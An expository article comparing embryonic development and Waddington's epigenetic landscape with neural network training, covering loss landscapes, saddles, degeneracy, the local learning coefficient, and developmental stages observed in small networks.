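# Developmental biology analogies in the study of neural network training

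## What is biological development, and how did it come to be compared with training?

Developmental biology is the study of how an organism acquires its structure as it grows from embryo to adult. In recent years, some researchers who study artificial neural networks have borrowed its vocabulary and some of its questions to describe what happens inside a network during training. They ask which structures form, in what order, and whether the path training takes limits the result. Psychologists were comparing networks with growing children decades earlier.

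### From one cell to an organism

Textbooks describe animal development as a fairly fixed series of events, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Developmental Biology* (2015). A sperm cell fuses with an egg that already has some internal organisation. The fertilised egg then goes through cleavage, dividing repeatedly without growing, so the cells become more numerous and smaller. The resulting ball of cells folds inward at one end, and around this time three layers become distinct. Each layer later forms particular tissues. Nerve cells, for example, come from the outer layer. Organs form afterwards, as groups of cells interact and rearrange.

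During development, cells that started out alike become different, a process called differentiation. It produces muscle cells, neurons, lens cells, blood cells and hundreds of other types. With very few exceptions, they all contain the same genes, according to course notes from CSJMU (2021), an Indian university, so a neuron differs from a muscle cell in which genes it uses. Cells differentiate through a series of branchings, each of which narrows what their descendants can become. In blood, for example, a single kind of stem cell gives rise to two intermediate kinds. One produces red cells and several kinds of white cell, and the other produces T and B lymphocytes.

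Much of the information that guides a cell's development comes from its neighbours. About three hours after fertilisation, a fruit fly embryo has 14 repeating units along its length. In part of each unit, the protein Engrailed accumulates and triggers production of Hedgehog, a protein that cells release. Hedgehog switches on another released protein, Wingless, which keeps the first two in production. This loop maintains the boundaries between units, and the units later become the segments of the body. Hans Spemann and Hilde Mangold had shown the power of such signals much earlier. *Deciphering animal development through proteomics* recounts how they grafted a small region from the back of one early embryo onto the belly side of another, where a second body axis grew, in effect a conjoined twin. Host cells helped form it, so the graft had changed what those cells became.

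Embryos can also recover from drastic interference, which biologists discovered while trying to show the opposite. In 1888 Wilhelm Roux killed one cell of two-celled frog embryos with a hot needle, got half-formed embryos, and concluded that each cell's fate was already settled. Hans Driesch agreed and set out in 1891 to confirm the result in sea urchins. According to Kearl's *The Potency of the First Two Cleavage Cells in Echinoderm Development*, Driesch shook batches of about a hundred two-celled embryos hard for five minutes in a small glass container, separating about ten cells per batch, until he had around fifty. At first the isolated cells divided as if each were still half of an embryo, but the next morning he found small, complete larvae. Jesse McClendon got the same result with frogs in 1910, which suggested that Roux's embryos were half-formed because he had left the dead cell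 in place.

Driesch also pressed early embryos between glass plates to change the direction of the third division, which redistributed the nuclei. If something in the nucleus dictated a cell's fate, the embryos should have been deformed, but they developed normally. Oxford University Press' *Further Development 2.2* presents the experiment as confirmation that a cell's fate depends on its circumstances. Biologists use the term "regulation" for this capacity to reach a normal form after a disturbance. Regulation can also preserve proportions. *Embryonic scaling* illustrates half-sized sea urchin larvae and frog tadpoles with the normal layout. *Self-organized tissue mechanics underlie embryonic regulation* (Caldarelli, Chamolly and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments in which one divided bird embryo produced several complete ones.

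Comb jellies, tusk shells and solitary sea squirts lack regulation because factors from the mother determine the fate of their cells early, according to *Unraveling the regulative development and molecular mechanisms of identical sea urchin twins*. More than a century after Driesch, biologists still poorly understand the molecular mechanisms behind regulation.

### How a network trains

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. A language network takes in text and uses its weights to compute a probability for each word that might come next. Before training, the weights are random, so the predictions are useless.

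The loss is a single number for how wrong the outputs are. For a network that predicts words it is usually the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the word that actually came next: a confident correct prediction adds almost nothing, a confident wrong one adds a lot. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. For each weight *w* the computer works out the slope, meaning how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose, and moves the weight a little in the opposite direction:

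new *w* = old *w* − η × (slope of the loss with respect to *w*)

Here η, the learning rate, is a small positive number. With a learning rate of 0.01, a weight of 0.50 whose slope is 2 becomes 0.48. The computer updates all the weights at once using a small batch of examples, then repeats the step with the next batch, many thousands of times. Researchers often picture the loss as the height of a landscape, called the loss landscape, in which each location is one possible setting of all the weights. Training is then a walk downhill, slightly erratic because each batch gives a slightly different slope.

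A run also depends on chance, in the initial weights and in the order of the data. The seed is the number that fixes these choices, so two runs with different seeds start in different places and take different paths even when everything else is equal. Random initial weights allow the units in a layer to become different from one another. If the units all began with identical weights, they would receive identical corrections and stay identical. The cells of an embryo must also come to differ, but they do so by other means, including the uneven contents of the egg and the signals between cells.

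A checkpoint is a copy of a network's weights saved at one point in training. Researchers use a series of checkpoints to study training roughly as embryologists use embryos preserved at successive ages to study development. Checkpoints have one advantage over preserved embryos, which is that researchers can restart training from any of them, change something and observe the effects.

### Embryo, child and species

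People who describe training in biological terms are making one of three comparisons, and they often move between them without notice.

If a network is compared to an embryo, its internal parts correspond to cells or tissues, and the problem is to explain how parts that began alike came to do different jobs. If it is compared to a growing child, the whole network is the learner and the training data are its experience, and the problem is to find the order in which abilities appear and how much experience each one needs. In the comparison with evolution, training corresponds to natural selection over many generations, the loss corresponds to reproductive success, and the weights are closer to a genome than to a body.

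Comparing training to an embryo's development leads to different expectations than comparing it to a child's learning. A sea urchin embryo forms a gut without seeing examples of guts, whereas a child learns whatever language the people around it speak. A network is much more like the child in this respect, since a network trained on French learns to predict French. An argument that uses the reliability of embryos to support a claim about what a network will learn from its data therefore switches from one comparison to the other.

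In the preprint *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, Kendiukhov (2025) makes all three comparisons. He likens studying finished networks to anatomy and studying their formation to embryology. He also draws parallels with how children acquire language and thought. Finally, he asks which rival circuits (groups of network parts that together carry out one computation) a given circuit competed with and replaced, which is a question about selection. Evidence for one comparison does not support the others, although making all three is not in itself a mistake.

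### The proposal of 2023

The embryological comparison took its present form in *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, a research plan posted on the forum LessWrong on 12 July 2023. Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel, the mathematician Daniel Murfet and Stan van Wingerden wrote it after a meeting between specialists in singular learning theory and people who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend. Singular learning theory, founded by Sumio Watanabe, is a branch of statistics for models, such as neural networks, in which many different settings of the weights produce the same function.

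Interpretability researchers try to find out what computations happen inside a network, and they had mostly examined networks after training. The four authors proposed to follow the structure as it forms, one phase transition (an abrupt change in internal organisation) at a time. They chose the name because developmental biologists likewise explain a finished organism through the key steps that led to it. They credited Naomi Saphra with an earlier, very similar proposal to study the whole of training, though her title, *Interpretability Creationism*, alludes to evolution rather than embryonic development.

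The plan refers to biology at one point in its argument. Every mouse is unique, but the organs of all mice fit together in the same way and have the same functions, and biology could not exist as a science without that regularity. A science of the inside of neural networks would similarly need structures that recur across networks. The analogy explains this requirement well, but it is not evidence that networks meet it.

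The mathematics came from statistical physics and Watanabe's theory, and Hoogland and colleagues acknowledged a gap in applying it to training. In the theory, a phase transition is a sudden shift in a probability distribution over all possible weights as more data come in. A training run is a single point moving through the space of weights, and physics has no phase transitions for a single particle. They conjectured that most abrupt changes seen in training are still transitions in the theory's sense, because both kinds of change depend on the geometry of the same loss landscape. At the time, they had checked the details in one small model.

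They also listed ways the plan could fail. Perhaps only a few important structures form abruptly and the network acquires nearly everything else gradually. Abrupt changes might be too frequent to sort, or so large that each one involves most of the network. Or the structures might form abruptly but in isolation, with no way to combine them into an account of the whole network. Vanessa Kosoy, who reviewed the plan favourably, doubted that phase transitions should be central to it. She thought it would be more valuable to explain why networks do well on data they were not trained on, whether or not abrupt changes are involved.

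Researchers borrowed more terms from embryology the following year. In a February 2024 talk for the Topos Institute, *Probing the Developmental Landscape of Neural Networks*, Hoogland (2024) argued that networks pass through distinct stages on the way from a "pluripotent" state to a "differentiated" form. A pluripotent cell can still give rise to all the tissues of the body. The word fits an untrained network insofar as the same random weights could be trained for many different tasks, but it fits less well because a pluripotent cell holds a complete genome, while random weights hold no information about the task. By 2025 the language had reached conference papers, including *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025), which applied it to a small language model's attention heads, the components that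 move information between positions in a text.

### What an analogy can establish

An analogy between development and training may supply a word, a hypothesis, a method or shared mathematics, and each requires a closer match between the two than the one before. For example, a researcher can borrow the word "pluripotent" without making any prediction.

An analogy can suggest a hypothesis to test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the example of Joseph Priestley, who knew that a hollow shell of uniform density exerts no gravitational force on anything inside it. He noticed that a hollow charged sphere has no electrical influence inside it either, and suggested in 1769 that electrical force, like gravity, falls off with the square of the distance. The analogy made the idea worth testing, but testing it required evidence about electricity.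 The argument from mice likewise gives a reason to check whether separate networks develop the same structures.

A method borrowed from developmental biology is informative about networks only if the conditions that made it informative about embryos also hold for networks. Driesch could learn from shaking embryos apart because a separated cell can live and divide by itself, but a component cut out of a network does nothing. The nearest equivalent might be to delete one component and continue training the rest, though it is debatable whether that would answer Driesch's question.

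When two systems share the same mathematics, results about one can apply directly to the other. A swinging pendulum and an oscillating electric circuit obey the same equation, so a solution for one also solves the other. But the shared mathematics has to describe the quantities that the inference is about. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", applied to swans, and "is congruent with", applied to line segments, follow the same logical rules. These shared rules don't justify inferring that congruent line segments gather in groups because swans of the same colour do.

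An analogy can also guide research for years and turn out to be wrong. Some nineteenth-century physicists treated atoms as tuning forks and searched for musical harmonics in the light that atoms emit, until quantum theory gave an entirely different explanation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a misleading analogy may also become entrenched because researchers produce data that conform to it, which is arguably a strong reason to examine analogical reasoning critically. Researchers who look for developmental stages in neural network training have reason to take this danger seriously.

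The philosopher Mary Hesse divided analogies into three parts, using terms that go back to John Maynard Keynes in 1921. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* illustrates them by comparing gas molecules to billiard balls. The positive analogy consists of the features the two sides share, such as having mass. The negative analogy consists of the known differences, such as the colour of the balls. The neutral analogy consists of the features not yet known to be shared or different, and it is the source of new hypotheses. Hesse added a condition that is particularly relevant to comparing embryos with networks. A shared feature supports inferring a further one only if the two features are causally connected in the source, and no essential part of that causal connection is among the known differences.

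The positive analogy between embryos and networks includes the fact that both start with fairly uniform parts and end with specialised ones. The differences, which make up the negative analogy, are substantial. An embryo makes its cells as it develops, while an ordinary network has all its weights from the first step. Cells keep their genes and change which ones they use, whereas training overwrites the weights themselves. Every correction in training comes from a loss measured on data, which has no obvious counterpart in embryology. The neutral analogy contains most of the interesting questions: whether training reaches the same structure from different seeds, as embryos do after injury, whether the order in which parts form restricts what can form later, and whether a network reaches points after which it cannot go back.

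## Is the loss landscape a Waddington landscape?

The British embryologist Conrad Hal Waddington drew development as a ball rolling down a slope with branching valleys. *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares his drawing with the loss landscape and asks whether training has a counterpart to it. The same equation can describe the ball's descent and the network's, but most parts of one picture have no exact match in the other.

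### Waddington's picture

*Compelled by the Diagram* (Allen, 2015) traces the several earlier images that led Waddington to the landscape. In 1935 he used a photograph of a railway yard, where wagons roll down a hump and points sort them into sidings. His experiments on fruit flies suggested that genes control the points. One mutation, for example, makes a leg grow on a fly's head in place of an antenna. But a set of points acts only at its own junction, and Waddington thought that all the genes together influence every stretch of the route. In 1939 he therefore replaced the tracks with valleys in a surface. All the genes together shape a valley, much as rock formations do, and a few of them act at particular forks, where they can divert development into a side valley.

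Waddington introduced the name "epigenetic landscape" in *Organisers & Genes* (1940), whose frontispiece shows a river running down through branching valleys. The valleys' sloping sides represent stability. Development that is pushed off course, but not out of its valley, returns to its normal path. Waddington called this canalization.

The best-known version of Waddington's landscape is in his book *The Strategy of the Genes* (1957). A ball sits at the top of a slope whose valleys fork on the way down. A companion drawing shows the slope from underneath as a sheet pulled into shape by ropes tied to pegs in the ground. The pegs represent genes, and the ropes represent their chemical effects. Because many ropes pull on the sheet at once, no single peg determines the shape of a valley.

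The ropes correspond to gene effects that Waddington knew from experiment. In *Principles of Embryology* (1956) he described how the fruit fly's wing forms. Very many genes affect the process, and he had already described the abnormalities that about thirty of them produce. Some of these genes broaden the wing and others lengthen it, so its final shape depends on a balance between them. During what he called epigenetic crises, the balance is so delicate that a slight disturbance can have large effects. One such crisis occurs when the inflated wing contracts. Temperature shocks just before or during the contraction produced wings much like those of certain mutants.

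Waddington did not claim the landscape was a theory. Edinburgh University Library's *Waddington's epigenetic landscape* (2012) quotes his remark that it "cannot be interpreted rigorously". He kept it because he found even a vague mental picture comforting.

### A cell or an embryo?

Biologists disagree about what the ball represents. According to the abstract of a physics talk, *On phenotypic variation and Waddington's Landscape*, Francis Crick took the ball to be a single cell, whereas Waddington meant the whole embryo. Many recent papers, such as the review *From genes to patterns*, follow Crick. Others treat the ball as an organism. In the caption to one redrawn version, *Waddington's "Epigenetic Landscape"*, identical twins roll down the same surface and may end up in different valleys, one left-handed and the other right-handed. Waddington's own usage also varied. In 1956, he explained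 canalised paths using the example of a mass of tissue that becomes either a leg or a wing.

What a fork means depends on whether the ball is a cell or an embryo. If the ball is a cell, the forks lead to different cell types, and representing a body takes many balls because a body needs all the types. If the ball is an embryo, the forks lead to different bodies, such as a normal fly and a mutant one. In that case, a single ball cannot show an embryo forming both a liver and a brain. As Allen points out, the river of 1940 showed this better, because water flows down all the branches at once.

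### A landscape as an equation

To turn the drawing into mathematics, let *x* be a list of numbers that describe the state of the system, such as the activity of each gene in a cell. Let *V*(*x*; *p*) be the height of the surface at *x*, where *p* stands for the parameters that shape it, meaning the pegs and ropes and also any signals from outside. The state then moves downhill:

d*x*/d*t* = −∇*V*(*x*; *p*)

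The symbol ∇*V* means the list of slopes of *V* in every direction, and the minus sign makes the state move down them, faster where the surface is steeper. Mathematicians call *V* a potential and a system that obeys this equation a gradient system. Raju and Siggia (2023), in *A geometrical perspective on development*, give a simple example with two variables:

*V* = *x*₁⁴/4 − *x*₁²/2 + *x*₂²/2

This surface has two lowest points, at *x*₁ = −1 and *x*₁ = 1, both with *x*₂ = 0, which represent two cell types. The origin, between them, is a saddle, which is a minimum along *x*₂ and a maximum along *x*₁. A cell at the saddle is undecided, and a small push in either direction along *x*₁ determines its fate. Increasing a signal *p* that adds the term −*px*₁ tilts the surface towards the valley on the right, and enough tilt removes the valley on the left.

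A real network of genes need not have any such surface. In general, each gene's activity changes according to its own rule, d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *f*ᵢ(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ). These rules describe the slopes of a single surface only if gene *j* has the same effect on gene *i* as *i* has on *j*, in every state (∂*f*ᵢ/∂*x*ⱼ = ∂*f*ⱼ/∂*x*ᵢ). A gene that activates its own repressor breaks this condition. A surface also can't account for the many biological processes that repeat, because a system that always moves downhill can never return to where it started.

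Ao (2009), in *Global View of Bionetwork Dynamics*, recounts how such cycles had led people to conclude that a consistent landscape could not exist. Ao's solution divides the motion into a part that changes the height and a part that does not. A repeating cycle then runs around a level track. Raju and Siggia use a theorem of the mathematician Stephen Smale, which adds one ingredient to the gradient equation:

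d*x*/d*t* = −*g*(*x*)⁻¹ ∇*V*(*x*; *p*)

Here *g*, the metric, is a matrix that turns the path away from the steepest downhill direction without sending it uphill. The theorem applies to systems that have separate resting states and keep the same overall pattern of movement when their equations change slightly. Biologists have reason to expect this of cells that settle into a few stable types, but not of cells with a lasting rhythm. Because of the metric, two systems can have the same valleys and saddles but take different routes between them, so the surface alone does not determine where a ball will go.

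Another approach defines height by how often the system occupies each state, so that common states are lower than rare ones. The review *Integrating Dynamical Systems Modeling with Spatiotemporal scRNA-Seq Data Analysis* gives the formula *U* = −(σ²/2) log *p*ₛₛ, where σ is the strength of the random noise and *p*ₛₛ(*x*) is the long-run probability of finding the system at *x*. This works for systems that are not gradient systems, but *U* then describes only part of the motion, since a cell may keep circulating at a constant height.

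### Landscapes from cell data

In 2009 Ao knew of no developmental landscape that corresponded directly to data on how a system moves, but biologists have since built several. They seldom know every gene involved, so they often choose a simple surface with the right number of valleys and adjust it until simulated cells end up in the valleys in the observed proportions.

An early example concerns the worm *C. elegans*, in which each cell in a row takes one of three fates. Two of the fates contribute to the vulva, and the third is the default. A nearby "anchor" cell sends the signal to form a vulva. Raju and Siggia describe experiments that destroyed the anchor cell at different times. When it was destroyed early, every cell took the default fate, and when it was destroyed late, the worm developed normally. At intermediate times, the two vulval fates appeared in equal proportions. If the valleys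 for the three fates lay in a line, those proportions should have varied with the timing, so Corson and Siggia chose a different layout. Their model then predicted the results of other timed changes to the signals.

Sáez and colleagues varied the doses and timing of two signals given to mouse embryonic stem cells, measured five markers over five days, and sorted the cells into five populations. The cells first either became neural cells of the front of the body or entered an intermediate state. From that state they became either neural cells of the rear or mesoderm, which gives rise to muscle and other tissues. The first decision was sudden and the second was much more random, so Sáez and colleagues gave each its own small landscape and joined the two at the intermediate state. According to a talk abstract on the seminar listing World Wide, they fitted the model by approximate Bayesian computation,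 which simulates a model with many parameter settings and keeps those whose results resemble the data. The fitted model correctly predicted how the cells would respond to new combinations of signals, which is better evidence for it than a good fit to existing data.

The axes of these landscapes are abstract, however, and do not represent particular genes. Cislo, Delás and colleagues (2025), in *Reconstructing Waddington's Landscape from Data*, likewise model cell decisions as a flow over a surface reshaped by signals. They do so because exhaustive lists of molecular interactions are hard to interpret or fit to data. They note that earlier landscapes had few dimensions.

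Biologists do not yet know how general the approach is. They have analysed relatively few systems this way, according to *Dynamic Landscape Analysis of cell fate decisions provides predictive models*, and the handful of decision types that theory predicts may not be enough. Some cells may also not travel steadily downhill. *Evidence for close molecular proximity between reverting and undifferentiated cells* reports that cells on the way to becoming red blood cells can turn back, which suggests that they sometimes climb over a bump between one valley and the next.

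### The two landscapes compared

With very small steps, gradient descent follows the equation

d*w*/d*t* = −∇*L*(*w*)

where *w* is the list of all the weights and *L* is the loss. This is the gradient system of the previous equations with *w* in place of *x* and *L* in place of *V*. Biologists have to show that a potential exists, whereas in training it exists by construction, because the computer obtains each step by calculating the slopes of *L*. In this one respect Waddington's picture suits a neural network better than it suits an embryo. The match is not perfect, since the steps have a finite size and each batch of data gives slightly different slopes. Most large networks also learn by variants of gradient descent that rescale the step for each weight, which has an effect somewhat like that of the metric.

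The ball on the loss landscape represents the whole network. This matches the reading of Waddington's landscape in which the ball is an embryo, and two training runs with different seeds resemble identical twins. It does not match the reading in which the ball is a cell, where many balls cross one surface and become different parts of one body. People who describe attention heads as differentiating have the cell in mind, but an attention head corresponds to a subset of the ball's coordinates rather than to a separate ball.

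The height of the loss landscape is a measured error that researchers can calculate for any setting of the weights, including settings no run has visited. Waddington's height had no such definition, and his ball goes down mainly because development goes forward in time. Researchers who build landscapes from cell data assign low heights to the states cells tend to reach, whereas in training the weights move to a state because its loss is lower. In training, lower is also better, but a neuron at the bottom of one valley is no better than a skin cell at the bottom of another.

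Biologists can propose a measure of success for embryos, such as how reliably they form the same pattern of cells. Brückner and Tkačik (2025) argue in *Marr's three levels for embryonic development* that such a measure is a hypothesis to test, and that evolution may not have pushed development to the best possible score. Engineers choose the loss themselves, so they do not have to discover it this way.

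For a cell, genes and outside signals shape the surface, and the activity of those genes is also the position of the ball. A network's surface depends on the training data, the architecture and the formula for the loss. The weights are only a position on it, so nothing the network learns changes the value of *L* at any point.

With fixed data and a fixed objective, the loss surface does not change during training. It changes if engineers change the data, for example by moving a language model from general text to conversations. A cell's landscape, by contrast, keeps changing because its neighbours send new signals as they develop. *Sandscapes* (Boukacem, Mani and Francois, 2026) models this process, and in its model each unit that settles on a fate makes that fate less attractive to the rest. Similarly, when an ant caste becomes too numerous, its pheromones reduce the production of new members.

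Their model also shows that whether the surface is fixed or moves depends partly on what the ball represents. Each unit crosses a surface that shifts as the other units move, but if the ball represents the positions of all the units together, the same equations take it downhill on a single fixed surface. Likewise, a neural network's loss surface is fixed for the weights as a whole, but the surface for one attention head changes as the other weights change. The cell version of the analogy may therefore be more accurate for parts of a network than a drawing of the whole loss landscape would suggest.

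The word "valley" also causes confusion. In Waddington's drawing, a valley is a route from an early state to a late one, and its sides bring a disturbed embryo back to that route. In discussions of training, a valley is more often a region of low loss where a run ends. Its slopes guarantee only that the loss will go down, not that a disturbed run will return to its earlier path. Experiments are needed to determine whether the run still reaches the same result.

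### Many more than two dimensions

The ball in Waddington's landscape can move in only two horizontal directions, but a cell has thousands of genes whose activity can vary. *The intrinsic dimension of gene expression during cell differentiation* calls it an open question how far large-scale data support his picture in a space with so many dimensions. A network's loss landscape has a dimension for every weight. Hoogland and colleagues trained two kinds of network, one with about 50,000 weights and the other with about 3 million, and both are tiny by current standards.

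Even a very small example shows how the drawing can mislead. Suppose a network multiplies its input by *w*₁ and multiplies the result by *w*₂, and that it should output 1 when the input is 1. With squared error, the loss is

*L* = (*w*₁*w*₂ − 1)²

When both weights are 0, the loss is 1 and both slopes are 0. This point is a saddle, because the loss falls if both weights increase together and rises if one increases while the other decreases by the same amount. A training run that passes close to a saddle slows down and may look finished when it is not. Saddles are a greater concern in networks with more weights, because a point where every slope is 0 is a minimum only if no direction leads down from it, and a network with a million weights has a great many directions.

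The example also has a curve of lowest points. The loss is 0 wherever *w*₁*w*₂ = 1, including at the weights (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (10, 0.1). Moving along this curve changes the weights but not the loss, a property called degeneracy. The theorem that Raju and Siggia rely on excludes such surfaces because it requires separate resting states. It also requires the pattern to survive small changes, but here a slight penalty on large weights would replace the whole curve with one minimum near (1, 1) and another near (−1, −1). Results about cell landscapes therefore do not automatically carry over to loss landscapes.

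Pictures of loss landscapes can make connected solutions look separate. The loss is about 600 halfway along the straight line from (10, 0.1) to (0.1, 10). A plot along that line would show two valleys separated by a high ridge, even though a curve of zero loss connects the two ends. Any two-dimensional plot of a large network's loss is a similar slice through the landscape.

Some ridges exist in a small network but disappear in a larger one. In the example, every path from (1, 1) to (−1, −1) reaches a loss of at least 1. Suppose we add a second middle unit with weights *v*₁ and *v*₂, so that the loss becomes (*w*₁*w*₂ + *v*₁*v*₂ − 1)². We can then raise *v*₁*v*₂ from 0 to 1 while lowering *w*₁ and *w*₂ from 1 to 0, and lower *v*₁*v*₂ back to 0 while taking *w*₁ and *w*₂ on to −1. If the two products always add up to 1, the loss stays at 0 the whole way, so the two apparent fates are parts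 of one connected region. Researchers have found similar low-loss paths between the results of separate training runs in large image-recognition networks, so two runs that finish far apart have not necessarily gone down different valleys.

### Simple order on a large scale

None of these details affects Waddington's more general idea that a system with an enormous number of interacting parts may have only a few outcomes and a few routes to them. Raju and Siggia make this idea precise for cells. If a cell has three stable states and two outside controls, mathematicians can list every simple landscape it might have, however many genes are involved.

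Hoogland and colleagues suspect that something similar is true of training. They recorded how their networks' outputs changed over time and reduced each record to a curve in three dimensions. At some of the boundaries between stages, the curves turned sharply or began to circle a point. They took this as evidence of a simple large-scale landscape that governs the small-scale details. The three dimensions captured 56, 15 and 7 percent of the variation in the language model's outputs. A random walk through a space of very many dimensions gives about 61, 15 and 7 percent, so the argument has to rest on the sharp turns and circling. For the language model, those came from a single run.

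A Waddington landscape for network training, if one exists, would be distinct from the loss landscape and have as its axes a few broad features of the network's behaviour, each summarising a vast number of weight settings. Its height would presumably have to reflect both how many settings produce a given behaviour and how low their loss is, since a training run is more likely to find a behaviour that many settings share.

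## What do trained networks look like when studied as embryos?

Three studies have tracked networks through training and explicitly described them in terms of embryology. One treats an internal memory of the network as the cell, another treats the whole network as the cell, and the third treats a passage of text that the network reads as the cell. This choice determines what could differentiate and what would count as evidence that it did.

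### Memories that split

Boukacem, Leary and colleagues (2023), in *A Waddington landscape for prototype learning in generalized Hopfield networks*, trained a small network to sort images of handwritten digits. The network compares each image with 100 internal units called memories. A memory has one value for each of the image's 784 pixels, so researchers can display it as a picture and see what it has become. It also has ten labels, numbers between −1 and 1 that set how much a match with this memory counts for or against each digit. The network's score for a digit is

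score = *g*( Σ *l* × *F*(*M*·σ / *T*) ), where *F*(*x*) = *x*ⁿ if *x* > 0, and 0 otherwise

The sum runs over all the memories. *M*·σ measures how well memory *M* matches the image σ, *l* is the memory's label for that digit, *T* is a constant called the temperature, and *g* squeezes the result into the range from −1 to 1.

The power *n* determines how much the best matches dominate. Suppose one memory matches an image 90 percent as well as another. At *n* = 3, the weaker match has about 73 percent as much influence on the score, and at *n* = 30 only about 4 percent. Training adjusts the memories and labels by gradient descent, while *n* stays fixed throughout a run.

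With *n* = 3, the memories spread out in many directions at about the same time. At first the network recognised only 1s. Around epoch 370 (an epoch is one pass through the training images), it began to recognise some examples of almost every digit. The finished memories looked like disordered overlays of many digits.

With *n* = 30, the memories began nearly identical and soon all resembled a 1. By epoch 900 they had all become a blend of digits, mainly 1 and 9. One group then turned back into 1s, while the other became a blend of 4, 7 and 9 that split again later. Memories that ended as 3s and 5s were still identical at epoch 1800. The order in which the network learned the digits varied somewhat with the starting values and settings, but it was typically 1, 4 and 9 first, then 7, then 5 and 6, then 3 and 8, and finally 0 and 2.

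The blends are saddle points. Memories move towards a blend as long as they change together, but once they reach it, any small difference between them grows and they separate. Saddle points need not resemble anything in the training data. When Boukacem and colleagues trained a network only on 1s, 4s and 7s, its memories passed through a blend that looked like an 8 and then one that looked like a 9.

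To count the saddles, Boukacem and colleagues reduced the problem to two memories and two digits, *A* and *B*. Before the split, the memories are identical, and each is a mixture α*A* + β*B*. The program rescales the memories after every step, so the absolute values of α and β soon add up to 1. Two numbers then describe the whole state: α and a label that counts for one digit and against the other.

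At *n* = 20 this system has two stable resting states, each mostly one digit with a trace of the other, and an unstable one between them. "Stable" here means stable as long as the two memories remain identical. At *n* = 30 only one resting state is left, an almost even blend. Between these values, a stable and an unstable state meet and vanish in a saddle-node bifurcation. At still higher *n*, another saddle-node bifurcation brings the number of stable states back to two. These bifurcations occur as *n* changes between runs, and are different from the splits that happen within a run.

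The number of saddles affects the outcome. Boukacem and colleagues again used 100 memories, trained them on 1s, 7s and 9s, and started every memory close to a 1 in some runs and close to a 7 in others. At high temperature, for most values of *n*, the runs that started near a 1 ended with a very high proportion of 1s, and those that started near a 7 ended with a very low proportion. The two digits were balanced only at intermediate *n*, where all the runs passed through the same saddle. Boukacem and colleagues call the learning canalized because memories with the same eventual identity follow the same path. In Waddington's stronger sense, a canalized system reaches the same end from different starts, and these runs show that the network does so only for some settings.

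Their closest parallel with biology came from raising the temperature. As it rose at *n* = 25, digits disappeared from the finished memories in roughly the reverse of the order in which they were learned, beginning with 0 and 2, until only 1s remained. The memories had become stuck at saddles they would normally have left. Biologists can likewise hold stem cells at an intermediate stage by keeping them in the right mixture of signals.

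Memories are convincing analogues of cells because there are many of them, they begin alike, and they specialise while influencing one another. Few networks, however, have parts that are so easy to inspect. Boukacem and colleagues point out mathematical links with transformers, the type of network behind current language models, but leave open whether saddles in transformers would split in the same way.

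### A measure of degeneracy

Hoogland and colleagues compared the whole network to a cell. They reasoned that although no two cells are exactly alike, cells of the same type pass through the same recognisable stages, and that networks might too. They tracked degeneracy with the local learning coefficient (LLC), a measure from singular learning theory, so that they could look for stages without deciding beforehand what should appear in them.

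Take a minimum of the loss and consider all the nearby weights whose loss is at most ε higher. Let *V*(ε) be the volume they occupy. As ε shrinks towards zero, the volume shrinks roughly as

*V*(ε) ≈ *c* ε^λ

where *c* is a constant and the exponent λ is the LLC. (The full formula also has a power of log(1/ε), which matters less.)

For the loss *w*₁² + *w*₂², these weights form a disc with area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is just *w*₁², the second weight has no effect and the weights form a strip of width 2√ε, so λ is ½. Making ε a hundred times smaller makes the disc a hundred times smaller, but the strip only ten times smaller. The loss (*w*₁*w*₂ − 1)² also has an LLC of ½ at every minimum, because its minima form a curve and moving along the curve doesn't change the loss. Doubling the loss everywhere makes a valley steeper but leaves λ unchanged, so the LLC doesn't measure how wide or steep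 a valley is.

Nobody can compute this volume directly for 3 million weights, so Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC with random walks. Each walk starts at a checkpoint and takes a few hundred small steps, with one pull towards lower loss and another back towards the checkpoint. Then

estimated LLC = *n*β × (average loss during the walk − loss at the checkpoint)

where the constant *n*β (this *n* is a number of examples) sets the strength of the pull towards lower loss. If many changes to the weights barely affect the loss, the walk rarely climbs and the estimate is low.

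The LLC is defined only at a minimum, and a network in the middle of training is not at one. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, the later version of the same study, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025) still obtained stable estimates when the pull back to the checkpoint was strong enough. They have no theory of why this works. Citing Waddington, they raise the possibility that the estimate may describe a surface other than the loss, on which the current weights are a resting point.

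Hoogland and colleagues expected stages because of a result from Bayesian statistics, in which data shift belief among the possible settings of the weights. After *n* examples, the region around a minimum has a score of approximately *n* × loss + λ log *n*, where λ is the LLC, and belief concentrates where the score is lowest. Suppose one region has a loss of 0.10 and an LLC of 5, and another has a loss of 0.05 and an LLC of 20. The first region has the lower score until about 2,300 examples, after which belief moves quickly from the simpler solution to the more accurate one. Gradient descent is not Bayesian inference, but by analogy they treated pauses in the rise or fall of the LLC as boundaries between stages.

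### Five stages of a small language model

Their language model has about 3 million weights and two layers of eight attention heads. They trained it for 50,000 steps to predict the next token, meaning the next word or piece of a word. The LLC divided the run into five stages:

| Stage | Last step | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What formed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Prediction from the current token alone |
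| LM2 | 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Use of token positions; common sequences of three or four tokens |
| LM3 | 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.6 | Heads that attend to the previous token |
| LM4 | 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.6 | Induction heads |
| LM5 | 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.8 | No significant change found |

An induction head continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text. Suppose the surname "Dursley" appears, split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". When "D" occurs again, the network should predict "urs". A previous-token head in the first layer records at the position of "urs" that "D" came just before it. An induction head in the second layer matches the new "D" to that record and raises the probability of "urs". Together, the two heads form an induction circuit, which allows the network to use a name that did not appear in its training data. This is a simple case of in-context learning, in which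 a network uses earlier text to improve its predictions without changing its weights.

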